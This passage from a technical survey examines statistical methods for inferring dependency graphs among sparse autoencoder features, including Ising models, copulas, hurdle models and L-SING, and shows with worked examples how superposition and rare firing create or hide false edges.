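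This cancellation depends on the firing rates. If A and C each fire on 1 per cent of tokens and B is their exact exclusive-or, B has a correlation of 0.70 with each of them. A and C almost never fire together, so the exclusive-or behaves much like an "or", and a linear method can easily detect the links.

With rare features, a more plausible cause of missed edges is a relation between two features that reverses with context. Suppose half the tokens are code and half are prose, and one feature fires on all the code. Two other features each fire on 10 per cent of tokens in both halves. They fire together on 2 per cent of the code tokens and never in prose. Overall they fire together on 1 per cent of tokens, exactly as often as independent features would, and neither correlates with the code feature. The graph of the three features is again empty, although when one of the two fires, the other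 is twice as likely to fire in code and never fires in prose.

Some nonlinear replacements for partial correlation can also miss conditional dependence. The partial copula, which Justus and Vieira propose as a nonlinear analogue, correctly shows independence in their $Z^2$ example. But it also averages the dependence over the values of the conditioning variable, so opposite signs can cancel. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) gives an example in which its measure is zero even though the variables are conditionally dependent. In *Learning Local Neighborhoods of Non-Gaussian Graphical Models*, Liaw, Morrison and colleagues prevent cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging. However, their method assumes a smooth probability density, which a feature does not have if most of its values are exactly zero.

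Linear regression can detect the exclusive-or if it has a column for the product $AC$, which is 1 when both features fire:

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid A, C] = 0.1 + 0.8A + 0.8C - 1.6AC.$$

### Which graphs the ordinary inverse recovers

Both repairs add columns so that a linear fit can match every average. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright (2013) worked out when such columns are necessary for variables with finitely many values, assuming every combination of values is possible.

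They begin with four on/off variables. When the variables form a chain, the ordinary precision matrix has zeros in the right places, as it would for Gaussian data. When they form a ring, 1–2–3–4–1, the matrix has no zeros, so the graph gains false edges between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4. Variables 2 and 4 are independent once 1 and 3 are known, but the average of variable 2 depends on which of four joint states 1 and 3 are in, and a linear fit on $X_1$ and $X_3$ generally cannot match all four averages. Adding the product $X_1X_3$ lets the fit match them, and the entry for 2 and 4 becomes exactly zero. The entry for 1 and 3 remains nonzero, although they also have no edge.

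The general rule uses a *triangulation* of the graph, which adds edges until every ring of four or more features has a shortcut across it. The resulting graph consists of overlapping groups in which every pair of features has an edge. The features that two neighbouring groups share form a *separator*. In the four-feature ring, the shortcut 1–3 creates the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, with separator {1, 3}. Loh and Wainwright prove that if every separator is a single feature, the ordinary inverse covariance of on/off features has a zero for every missing edge. This result covers every graph without rings, and graphs made of triangles that meet at single corners. If a separator contains several features, the guarantee requires extra columns for their joint states.

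A variable with more than two values needs an indicator column for every value except one. This is why the three-level B produced a false edge even though A–B–C is a chain. An on/off feature is already its own indicator, so a chain of on/off features doesn't produce this kind of false edge.

The guarantee is weaker for edges that do exist. Their entries are nonzero for "almost all" parameter values, but exact cancellations can still make them zero. In the balanced exclusive-or, for example, the true graph is a triangle, yet the ordinary precision matrix has zeros for all three edges.

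The parameters of Loh and Wainwright's ring imply a partial correlation of 0.003 for each false edge and about 0.10 for each true one, so a modest penalty or cut-off would remove the false edges. But each variable in that ring is on 98 per cent of the time. In a ring of rare features, where each feature fires on 1.6 per cent of tokens and each link multiplies the odds of firing together by 20, the false edges have a partial correlation of 0.028 and the true ones 0.21. A cut-off could still separate them, but it would also remove any true link with a partial correlation of 0.028 or less.

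Choosing the right products requires a triangulation of the true graph, but that graph is what the analyst is trying to find. Loh and Wainwright avoid this problem by regressing each feature on the products of all sets of up to $d$ other features, where $d$ is an upper limit on the number of neighbours. With 131,072 features and $d = 2$, each regression would include 8.6 billion products. They therefore use correlation to screen for candidate neighbours first. In tests on grids of up to 256 variables with four neighbours each, they kept ten candidates per variable, which adds 375 products. This version needed about as many observations to recover the graphs as logistic regression, a method designed for on/off outcomes.

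Like any correlation screen, this one would discard both inputs of the balanced exclusive-or before forming their product. The sample size in the guarantee also grows with $4^d$, which is 256 for four neighbours and about a million for ten.

### When the covariances themselves are unreliable

The errors above remain even when the precision matrix is known exactly, so they are errors of interpretation. Rare, uneven firing also makes that matrix hard to estimate.

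The graphical lasso does not need Gaussian data to estimate a precision matrix. Ravikumar and colleagues show that, without the penalty, its objective is optimal at the true inverse covariance for any distribution. Their error bounds depend on how far the sample covariances are from the true ones. The required number of tokens grows with $\log p$, where $p$ is the number of features, only if the tails are Gaussian-like. If only the first eight moments are bounded, it grows with $\sqrt p$, which is about 362 for 131,072 features, compared with about 12 for $\log p$. An on/off feature has finite moments of every order, but they can be very large. At a firing rate of 0.1 per cent, its fourth moment after standardisation is about 1,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable.

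Lasso regression doesn't need Gaussian predictors either. *Square-Root Lasso* (2010) uses *restricted eigenvalue* conditions on the predictors' sample covariance matrix, which roughly require that combinations dominated by a few predictors keep some variance in the sample. *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime* (Mesforush and Parhi, 2026) considers predictors that are linear mixtures of independent, light-tailed variables. It proves that when few true coefficients are nonzero, the error in the estimated coefficients approaches the error for Gaussian predictors with the same covariance.

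That result assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the predictors plus independent noise. The three-level example doesn't meet this assumption. The best linear prediction of A includes C, so the lasso can estimate that prediction very accurately and still give C a nonzero coefficient.

Spiky predictors can break the restricted-eigenvalue condition. If two rare features fire only on the same few sampled tokens, with proportional strengths, some combination of them has zero variance in the sample, and the regression cannot identify which one is the neighbour. *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width* (2026) describes a construction by Lecué and Mendelson in which the predictors are uncorrelated and have bounded fourth moments, yet the condition can fail when $n\log n$ is below roughly $p$. For 131,072 features, that is about 14,000 observations, ignoring constants. A million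 tokens is well above this, but assuming bounded fourth moments is optimistic for SAE features. *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) requires only slightly more than four moments, but also uses a constant that limits how spiky the predictors are. This constant is at least 32 for a feature with a firing rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.7 for Gaussian predictors.

One remedy is to shrink extreme values before the regression, as in *A Shrinkage Principle for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2016). This helps when a feature occasionally fires far more strongly than usual, but not when a feature is on/off, because lowering its one nonzero value only rescales the column, which doesn't change its correlations.

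Robust covariance estimators, which give unusual observations less weight, are riskier. Nordhausen and Tyler show that many of them give nonzero correlations between independent variables when both are skewed. In their example, two independent variables take the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, and one popular estimator gives them a correlation of −0.5. SAE features are much more skewed, and such an estimator would give less weight to the observations in which they fire. Applying the estimator to differences between pairs of observations gives independent variables a correlation of zero, but a million tokens form about 500 billion pairs.

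### Symptoms to check

An analyst can look for several signs of these problems in the fitted graph:

- Curved residuals. Sort the tokens by the value of a strong neighbour, divide them into bins and average the target's residual in each. In the three-level example the averages come from a regression on B alone and are 0.13, −0.27 and 0.13, where a straight-line relation would give values near zero. If the edge disappears once the neighbour has a column for each level, curvature probably caused it.
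- Edges carried by a few tokens. Each token contributes the product of its two residuals to the partial covariance, so it is easy to find the largest contributions. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of a million tokens, with strength 1 except on one shared token, where both have strength 20. Their correlation is 0.80, and removing that token brings it to almost exactly zero.
- Edges that vanish when activations are made binary. In the same example, the on/off correlation is only 0.01, because strength no longer matters. But a vanishing edge can also be real, as with the "some of" and "all of" features, whose relation lies in their relative strengths.
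- Edges that change with the binary cut-off. In the three-level example, counting B as on only at 2 removes the false edge, while counting it as on at 1 or 2 raises the partial correlation from 0.28 to 0.54. The second cut-off hides the difference between weak and strong firing, which then acts as a hidden common cause of A and C.
- Links that change sign with context. Computing a pair's correlation separately for code and prose, or for tokens where a third feature does and does not fire, can reveal a dependence that averages to zero. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 375 trillion triples, so this is practical only for contexts chosen in advance.

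## Models for activations that are mostly zero

Correlation gives a poor idea of how strongly two rare features are linked. Suppose two features each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and fire together on 50. By chance they would fire together about once, so the link is strong, yet their correlation is only about 0.05. The *odds ratio* describes it better. This is the odds that one feature fires when the other does, divided by the odds that it fires when the other doesn't:

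$$\frac{50/950}{950/998{,}050} \approx 55.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that two features are independent. If two features each fired on half of all tokens and the odds ratio between them was 55, their correlation would be 0.76.

Unequal firing rates make the problem worse. If a feature with a firing rate of 0.0001 fires only when a feature with a rate of 0.01 also fires, their correlation is about 0.10, the highest possible at those rates, even though their odds ratio is infinite.

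### The Ising model

The *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, replaces partial correlations with odds ratios. Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

The parameter $b_i$ adjusts how often feature $i$ fires, and $W_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between features $i$ and $j$. With all other features held fixed, the odds ratio of the pair is $e^{W_{ij}}$. If $W_{ij} = 0$, the two features are therefore conditionally independent given the others, as they would be for a zero entry in the precision matrix of Gaussian data.

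The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every combination of on and off, which for 131,072 features has $2^{131{,}072}$ terms. Predicting one feature from the others avoids it, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(x_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(x_i = 0 \mid \text{rest})} = b_i + \sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

This is a logistic regression. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, fit one per feature with a lasso penalty and take the features with nonzero coefficients as its neighbours. The procedure is neighbourhood selection with a different regression, and the AND and OR rules work as before.

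The logistic version removes the false edges that the precision matrix gives for a ring of on/off features. In the earlier ring of rare features, each link multiplied the odds by 20. With unlimited data and no penalty, the logistic coefficients for that ring are $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ for the true edges and exactly zero for the false ones.

### What the guarantee covers

Ravikumar and colleagues prove that the method finds the right graph with high probability under two main conditions. A feature's neighbours must not be nearly redundant with one another, and features outside the neighbourhood must not be too predictable from those inside it. These resemble the conditions for linear neighbourhood selection, but each token has a weight of $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the target feature fires given the others. The weight is 1 when $q$ is one half and 0.004 when $q$ is 0.001, so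 most tokens carry very little information about a rare feature's links.

The required number of observations grows as $d^3\log p$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours and $p$ the number of features. It grows as $d^2\log p$ if the conditions hold in the sample itself. If the largest hub has 100 neighbours, $d^3$ is one million.

The theorem also guarantees recovery only for edges above a minimum strength. With a million independent tokens and 131,072 features, that minimum is an odds ratio of about 9 even if every other constant takes its best possible value, and SAE features are far from this best case. The theorem's model codes off and on as −1 and +1 and has no $b_i$ term, so every variable must be on exactly half the time. Adding the term to the regression is easy, but the theorem then no longer applies as stated.

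### Penalties, empty cells and cost

Switching from linear to logistic regression doesn't remove the problem of scale. At the start of the fit, a feature enters the regression only if its covariance with the target exceeds the penalty. The pair that fires together 50 times has a covariance of 0.000049. Two features that each fire on half the tokens exceed that with an odds ratio of only 1.001, so a single penalty on the raw columns would select this trivial link first. Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation, and multiplying the penalty by the standard deviation of the target, makes the entry rule a cut-off on correlation again. The odds ratio is a better measure of strength, but it doesn't make rare links easier to detect.

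If one feature fires only when another does, their table of joint counts has an empty cell, and the unpenalised coefficient grows without limit. The penalty keeps the coefficient finite but then mostly determines its size. The same happens in the negative direction when two features never fire together, even if only one joint firing was expected.

In general the method takes on the order of $\max(n,p)\,p^3$ operations for $n$ observations and $p$ features, or about $2\times10^{21}$ for a million tokens and 131,072 features. Sparse data require far fewer operations. With 134 active features per token, one pass over a million tokens touches 134 million entries, so 100 passes for each of the 131,072 regressions take about $1.8\times10^{15}$ steps. The solver must code "off" as 0 to get this reduction, because the −1/+1 coding leaves no zeros to skip.

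### When firing patterns are not enough

An on/off table discards the strength of each activation, so an Ising model fitted to it still has the false edge between features A and C that a low cut-off produced in the three-level example. When levels 1 and 2 of B both count as "on", A and C have an odds ratio of 21 among tokens where B is on.

The model also has no terms that combine three features, so it detects no dependency when three features are related by a balanced exclusive-or. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested whether such combinations matter in recordings of real neurons. The method adds inputs to a logistic model one at a time, choosing the most informative input at each step, and stops when the model correctly predicts how often the target neuron is active together with each of the other neurons.

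Models of 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus explained over 90 per cent of a neuron's variability, and 214 inputs were enough for the median neuron. In the visual cortex, 108 inputs out of more than 11,000 neurons gave a similar result. The hippocampus models also predicted 99.85 per cent of the three-way correlations to within measurement error, although they were fitted using only pairs. An analyst could run the same check on SAE features by comparing predicted and observed counts for triples.

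Two details limit how well the method applies to neural network features. Lynn considered only inputs that were active together with the target at least once, which leaves out features that exclude each other completely. The weights can also reflect unobserved neurons or other shared causes, so they do not measure synapses.

### An Ising model of SAE features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) applies the Ising model directly to SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find groups of features that jointly represent one continuous concept, such as temperature or colour. A strongly negative Ising link can connect such features even though they may have dissimilar directions and exclude each other.

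The procedure has four steps:

1. Code each feature as +1 if its activation is above zero and −1 otherwise.
2. Fit all the links together by maximising the *pseudo-likelihood*, which multiplies each feature's probability given the others and so avoids $Z$. Each pair has a single link, so there is no need for an AND or OR rule.
3. Choose the penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which charges for every additional edge.
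4. Group the features with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely linked communities. It uses the absolute size of the links, so strong exclusion also holds a group together. Then check that a few directions account for most of the variation within each group.

The penalty in the third step is small for a large dictionary. With the setting that Bhalla and colleagues used, a million tokens and 131,072 features, an edge has to improve the log-likelihood by about 12.8. If two features would fire together once by chance, ten joint firings are enough to meet this threshold. Roughly 1,400 pairs of independent features would reach that count.

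Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each observation by adding points from four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million observations and used another million for evaluation. The Ising links formed clean blocks that matched the shapes when the SAE allowed about 8 to 16 active features. With fewer active features, individual features represented several shapes and the blocks were weak, while with more, the blocks broke into fragments. Decoding the activations through the recovered groups reproduced the original shapes.

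This test checks the fit against known groups, which is easier to pass than a check against known edges. The shapes were chosen at random, so the data contained no related concepts, such as cooking verbs and units of measure, whose features fire together. The test doesn't show whether the fit can separate features of the same concept from features of different concepts that often appear in the same text, which is one of the reasons Bhalla and colleagues give for using the fit. With 8 of 512 active, the synthetic features also had an average firing rate of 1.6 per cent, eight times that of the SAE used in the next test.

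For real data they used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile. They took three known concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature), picked the top three features for each, and compared five ways of measuring the similarity of these nine features:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ising links | Among the two clearest separations |
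| Probability that one feature fires when the other does | Among the two clearest separations |
| Pointwise mutual information | Less clear |
| Correlation of activation strengths | Did not recover the groups |
| Similarity of decoder directions | Did not recover the groups |

Two measures separated the groups best, and about equally well: the Ising links and the probability that one feature fires when another does. The second measure ignores all the remaining features, so conditioning on them brought no visible benefit on these 36 pairs. Ordinary correlation failed, which suggests that the choice of scale mattered more than conditioning.

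In the last test, which had no labels, Bhalla and colleagues ran the pipeline on an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 64 fire on an average token. It returned separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. The paper does not state how many features or tokens this fit used, and it gives no error rate for the communities. It also describes grouping features after training as a workaround, because many features respond to several parts of a concept, which makes the links between features less clear.

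The type of SAE also matters, because a zero link is equivalent to conditional independence only if every pattern of firing is possible. A TopK SAE with exactly 64 active features per token doesn't meet this condition. If 63 other features fire, a given feature must fire too, and if 64 others fire, it can't, so every feature depends on all the rest. The SAE in the unlabelled test was a BatchTopK model, which fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. The number can vary from one token to the next, so the problem is much weaker.

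Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, adapted the recipe to attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer. Xu counted a head as "on" when its attention was more concentrated than its own median, so every head was on for half of the 2,000 inputs. SAE features can't be balanced this way because their median is zero. In all four tests on two ordinary models, removing the heads in an Ising group did more damage than removing random heads. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, removing the group improved the predictions. The clustering in that model had clearly beaten a control with randomly divided inputs, so a statistically real group may still do nothing useful for the model.

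### Rank correlations and tied zeros

Copula models keep the strengths of the activations. They treat each feature as a transformed Gaussian variable, and the goal is to estimate the correlations between the underlying Gaussian variables. In the *nonparanormal*, which Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman introduced in 2009, each feature has an increasing function $f_j$ such that $f_1(X_1),\dots,f_p(X_p)$ are jointly Gaussian. Liaw and colleagues explain that the analyst estimates these functions, transforms the data and runs the graphical lasso on the result.

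Rank correlations make it unnecessary to estimate the functions, because an increasing function doesn't change the order of the values. Kendall's $\tau$ compares random pairs of tokens. It is the probability that two features move in the same direction from one token to the other, minus the probability that they move in opposite directions. For continuous variables, the correlation of the underlying Gaussians is

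$$\rho = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\tau\right).$$

The formula fails when most values are exactly zero. An increasing function moves all the zeros to the same new value, so the transformed feature still has 99.9 per cent of its values at one point and cannot be Gaussian. For the two features that fire on 1,000 tokens each and on 50 together, two random tokens tie on at least one feature in all but about 1 in 10,000 draws. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore about 0.0001, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.00015 even though their odds ratio is 55. A common correction for ties raises the result to 0.08, but the formula doesn't hold for the corrected $\tau$ either.

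Lai and Yin (2026) avoid the problem by using dense data. In *Learning nonparanormal concept graphs from language representations*, they represent each concept by a matrix of numbers from a language model and use rank correlations to estimate one precision matrix for the rows and another for the columns. The row precision matrix gives a graph of concepts. When they used the graph to help predict salaries, the error was lower than with competing methods. This is some evidence that the links are useful, but a salary task can't show which of them are direct. The nodes are also whole concepts, so the result is only weak evidence about SAE features.

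### The truncated Gaussian copula

Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, extend the copula to data with excess zeros. Each feature has a hidden value, and the measured activation is zero whenever the hidden value falls below a threshold. Their own application relates gene expression to micro-RNA in breast cancer patients, but the estimated correlations can also serve as input to a graph estimator:

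1. Find each feature's threshold from its share of zeros. A firing rate of 0.001 puts it 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Compute Kendall's $\tau$ for each pair, ties included.
3. Find the hidden correlation that would produce this $\tau$ at these thresholds.
4. Adjust the resulting matrix so that it is a valid correlation matrix, since estimates made pair by pair may not fit together.
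5. Run the graphical lasso or neighbourhood selection on it.

The third step corrects the scale. Based only on whether the features fire, the pair with 50 joint firings has a hidden correlation of about 0.49. Negative correlations remain as hard to measure as before, because a count of zero joint firings is compatible with any negative value. A full dictionary also requires a lot of computation, because steps 2 and 3 cover 8.6 billion pairs and the usual adjustment in step 4 takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features.

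Edges in this model have a different meaning, because they describe dependence given the *hidden* values of the other features. Suppose the hidden values follow the A–B–C chain with correlations of 0.8, and each feature fires when its hidden value is above zero. The copula graph has no edge between A and C. But among tokens where B is off, A and C still have an odds ratio of 2.2, because B being off doesn't determine how far below zero its hidden value is. An Ising model of the same data would therefore include an A–C edge. Both graphs are correct, but if direct dependence is defined as what remains given the measured features, the A–C edge should be included.

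An SAE's features do have hidden values of this kind, which are the encoder's outputs before the threshold. An analyst can record them and check whether they behave as the copula assumes. They can't fully do so in the SAEs for GPT-2 small, which compute 32,768 of these values from the same 768 numbers. Generally, 768 of the values are enough to determine the rest, so their true correlation matrix has no inverse and the precision matrix that the method is meant to estimate doesn't exist. A penalised estimator still returns a graph, but it is unclear what its edges would mean.

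### Hurdle models

A truncated copula uses one correlation to describe both how often two features fire together and how their strengths are related. These can disagree, as they do for the "some of" and "all of" features, which fire together but change strength in opposite directions. A *hurdle model* gives firing and strength separate links. *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* (2016) develops one for genes, whose measured activity in a single cell is often zero. With $v_i = 1$ when $x_i$ is nonzero, its log-density is, up to a constant,

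$$v^\top G\,v + v^\top H\,x - \tfrac12\,x^\top K\,x.$$

The matrix $G$ links the firing of two features, $H$ links the firing of one feature with the strength of another, and $K$ links the strengths of two features. Two features have no edge only if their entries in all three matrices are zero. Without $H$ and $K$, the model reduces to an Ising model. If every feature always fired, it would be Gaussian.

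The model is again fitted one feature at a time. Each regression predicts whether the target feature fires and, if so, how strongly, from whether and how strongly every other feature fires. The penalty groups the entries for each pair of features, so they become zero together.

Including both columns fixes the three-level example. In a logistic regression for A, the coefficient is −4.39 for whether B fires and +4.39 for B's strength. The two terms cancel when B is 1 and add 4.39 to the log-odds when B is 2, which gives the correct probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. C then adds no information about A, so the false edge between them disappears.

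In simulations, the hurdle model could find more true edges than the Ising, Gaussian and nonparanormal alternatives when an oracle with access to the true graph controlled the share of false edges. Analysts have no such oracle, so the advantage could be smaller in practice. The model still performed well when the noise had heavier tails than it assumes and when the data came from a different model of how zeros arise. In one network, measurements pooled over ten cells did almost as well as single-cell measurements, but *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* presents this as an exception. For SAE features, there is a similar question of how well pooling tokens into sentences would work compared with using individual tokens.

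The model assumes that nonzero values are Gaussian given the other features. Raw activations are positive and often skewed, so it makes sense to take logarithms of the nonzero values first. The strength link is a harder problem because estimating it depends on tokens where both features fire. With 50 such tokens, a correlation between strengths has a standard error of about 0.14. Most pairs in a large dictionary have far fewer, and for these pairs the extra parameters mainly add noise.

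### Score matching

Models for positive, continuous data often have a normalising constant that is as hard to compute as the Ising model's $Z$. *Score matching* avoids it by fitting the slope of the log-density, $s_j = \partial \log p(x)/\partial x_j$, in which the constant disappears. For data that cannot go below zero, a common version chooses the parameters that minimise the average of

$$\sum_j\Big(\tfrac12 x_j^2 s_j^2 + x_j^2\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j} + 2x_j s_j\Big).$$

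If the model is a Gaussian restricted to positive values, this is a quadratic function of the entries of the precision matrix. Adding a lasso penalty then gives a problem about as easy to solve as ordinary lasso regression.

Every term in the score matching sum for feature $j$ has $x_j$ as a factor, so tokens where the feature is off contribute nothing to that sum. If a feature fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, the other 999,000 drop out. The remaining terms describe how strongly the feature fires when it is on, and all information about whether it fires is lost. Score matching is therefore suited to variables that are positive nearly everywhere, or to the part of a hurdle analysis that models firing strength.

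### L-SING

L-SING, the method of Liaw and colleagues, avoids choosing a formula for the dependence. For each feature it trains a neural network $S^k$ that takes all the features as input and converts feature $k$ into a standard Gaussian variable, whatever the values of the others. The network must be increasing in $x_k$. Training minimises the average of

$$\tfrac12\,S^k(x)^2 - \log\frac{\partial S^k}{\partial x_k}$$

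plus a penalty on how much the output changes with each input, which pushes the network to ignore irrelevant features. If $S^k$ is linear, Liaw and colleagues show that this reduces to neighbourhood selection with the lasso.

L-SING measures the strength of an edge as the average absolute value of $\partial^2 \log p/\partial x_j\,\partial x_k$, computed from the trained network on held-out data. In a Gaussian model, this is the absolute value of the corresponding entry in the precision matrix. Each pair of features gets two estimates, one from each feature's network, and L-SING averages them. The estimates are never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off below which to treat an edge as absent.

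If 99.9 per cent of a feature's values are exactly zero, the network can lower the training loss without limit by making its slope at zero steeper, because the loss includes the negative logarithm of that slope. Adding a little random noise to the zeros would prevent this, but the result would then depend on the amount of noise.

L-SING also requires a lot of computation. Liaw and colleagues applied it to gene data with more than 150 variables. For 131,072 features, a first layer of only 64 units would need 8.4 million weights in each feature's network, or 1.1 trillion in total. Screening could reduce this, but the usual screen uses correlations and would discard many of the nonlinear links that L-SING is chosen to find.

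### Which model suits which data

| Data | Model | What a missing edge means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off table of SAE features | Ising, one logistic regression per feature | Firing is independent given which other features fire | Ignores strength and three-way effects |
| Dense, skewed values, such as embeddings or most neuron outputs | Nonparanormal with rank correlations | Values are independent given the others | Fails with many tied zeros |
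| Mostly zeros, with one hidden value behind firing and strength | Truncated Gaussian copula | Hidden values are independent given the others | An SAE's hidden values have no precision matrix |
| Mostly zeros, with firing and strength related in different ways | Hurdle model | Firing and strength are both independent given the others | Needs many tokens where both features fire |
| Positive values with few or no exact zeros | Score matching | Values are independent given the others, if the chosen formula is right | Ignores tokens where the target is zero |
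| A few hundred smooth variables with nonlinear links | L-SING | Values are independent given the others | Breaks down on exact zeros and costs one network per variable |

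## How superposition creates and hides edges

All the models above treat an activation as a measurement of one feature. In superposition, the activation also includes part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's. This *interference* can make independent features look dependent and hide real dependencies. It arises before estimation, so a better estimator does not remove it.

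### Readings without a precision matrix

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, model each internal state as a sum of feature directions, weighted by nonnegative strengths that are mostly zero. For one token this is $h = Vf$, where the $p$ columns of $V$ are the directions, each of length 1, and $f$ holds the true strengths. The simplest way to read the features is to take the dot product of $h$ with each direction:

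$$y = V^\top h = Gf, \qquad G = V^\top V.$$

The matrix $G$ has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between directions elsewhere. If the true features have covariance $\Sigma$, the readings have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y) = G\,\Sigma\,G.$$

If the feature directions are perpendicular, $G$ is the identity and the readings have the same covariance as the features, $\Sigma$. But if the state has only $d$ dimensions, the rank of $G$ is at most $d$, and so is the rank of $G\Sigma G$. For 32,768 readings from the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this means that at least 32,000 independent combinations of the readings have zero variance, so the readings have no precision matrix. A sample covariance matrix computed from too few tokens is also singular, and more tokens can fix that, but they cannot raise the rank of $G\Sigma G$.

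Interference can also be much larger than the signal. If the directions are spread evenly and the features are independent with equal variance, then $G^2 = (p/d)\,G$. In GPT-2 small, interference would then contribute about 42 times as much variance to a reading as the feature itself. The correlation between two readings would equal the cosine between their directions, so it would depend only on the geometry of the dictionary.

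### Three features in a plane

Take three independent features with variance 1, whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each cosine is −0.5, so the first reading is

$$y_1 = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Each reading has variance 1.5 and each pair has covariance −0.75, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The three directions cancel, so the readings always sum to zero and any two of them determine the third.

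A common remedy for a matrix without an inverse is a *ridge*, a small constant $\varepsilon$ added to its diagonal. With a ridge on the correlation matrix, every pair has the partial correlation

$$-\frac{1}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

This is −0.83 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and −0.98 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the false links approach −1 as the correction shrinks. Penalised estimators also produce these false links. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the graphical lasso gives each pair a partial correlation of −0.67, and neighbourhood selection gives every coefficient the value −0.8. Both methods drop the three edges only when $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, a penalty that would also remove a real link between two otherwise isolated features with a correlation of 0.5.

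### Overlap that follows the data

Networks can give related features overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The words are the true features, so their correlations are known. Words that occur together received overlapping directions. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. Prieto and colleagues call this interference constructive because it helps the autoencoder rebuild its input. It was most prominent under strong compression or when training penalised large weights.

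In the linear case, the best compression to $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ combinations of features with the most variance. Applied to the A–B–C chain with two dimensions, it gives these results (the partial correlations of the readings use a ridge of 0.01 on the covariance matrix):

| Quantity | True features | Readings from two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation A–B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correlation A–C | 0.64 | 0.63 |
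| Partial correlation A–B | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Partial correlation A–C | 0 | −0.86 |

The correlations are fairly well preserved, but A and C, which have no direct dependence, now have a strong negative link. The reading for B is 0.36B + 0.34A + 0.34C, close to an average of all three features. Conditioning on this reading creates the negative link because the reading is a shared effect of A and C.

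The same thing happens in larger networks compressed this way. Inverting a covariance matrix gives the most weight to the combinations with the least variance, and the compression discards those combinations.

### What a ReLU removes

The usual explanation of why networks tolerate interference comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Their model compresses its features with a matrix $W$ and rebuilds them as

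$$\hat x = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. If features are rarely active, few interfere at once, and the ReLU can remove much of the remaining interference. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and 40, 80 or 160 features. Once each feature was zero at least 80 per cent of the time, no feature had a dimension to itself.

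Now let the three features in the plane be either 0 or 1, and apply a ReLU to the readings:

| Active features | Linear readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that fires alone is read correctly. If the features fire independently at rate $q$, the correlation of two readings after the ReLU is

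$$-\frac{q\,(0.75-q)}{1-1.5q+q^2}.$$

With the ReLU, sparsity removes nearly all of the false dependence, which is −0.25 when each feature fires half the time, −0.076 at 10 per cent and −0.0075 at 1 per cent. Without the ReLU, it is −0.5 at every firing rate.

Setting negative readings to zero does not correct the tokens where two features fire together, and each feature is still read at half its strength there. These tokens are also the evidence for a positive link. Suppose features 1 and 2 are the earlier pair, with 1,000 firings each and 50 joint firings in a million tokens, and feature 3 does not fire when either of them does. Their true correlation is 0.049, but their readings have a correlation of only 0.012. An on/off table would still give 0.049 if the cut-off is below 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 removes all 50 joint firings, so two strongly linked features appear never to fire together.

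Two features with exactly opposite directions are a worse case, because their activations cancel when equal, and no cut-off can then recover them. When Prieto and colleagues compressed 12 features with circular correlations into 6 to 10 dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU put the features in opposite pairs.

Directions at an acute angle cause the reverse error. If two independent features have a cosine of 0.6, either one firing at strength 1 gives the other a reading of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, they would then appear to fire together whenever either one fires. A cut-off of 0.7 separates them, but fails when one fires at strength 2 and gives the other a reading of 1.2.

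### Encoders that differ from decoders

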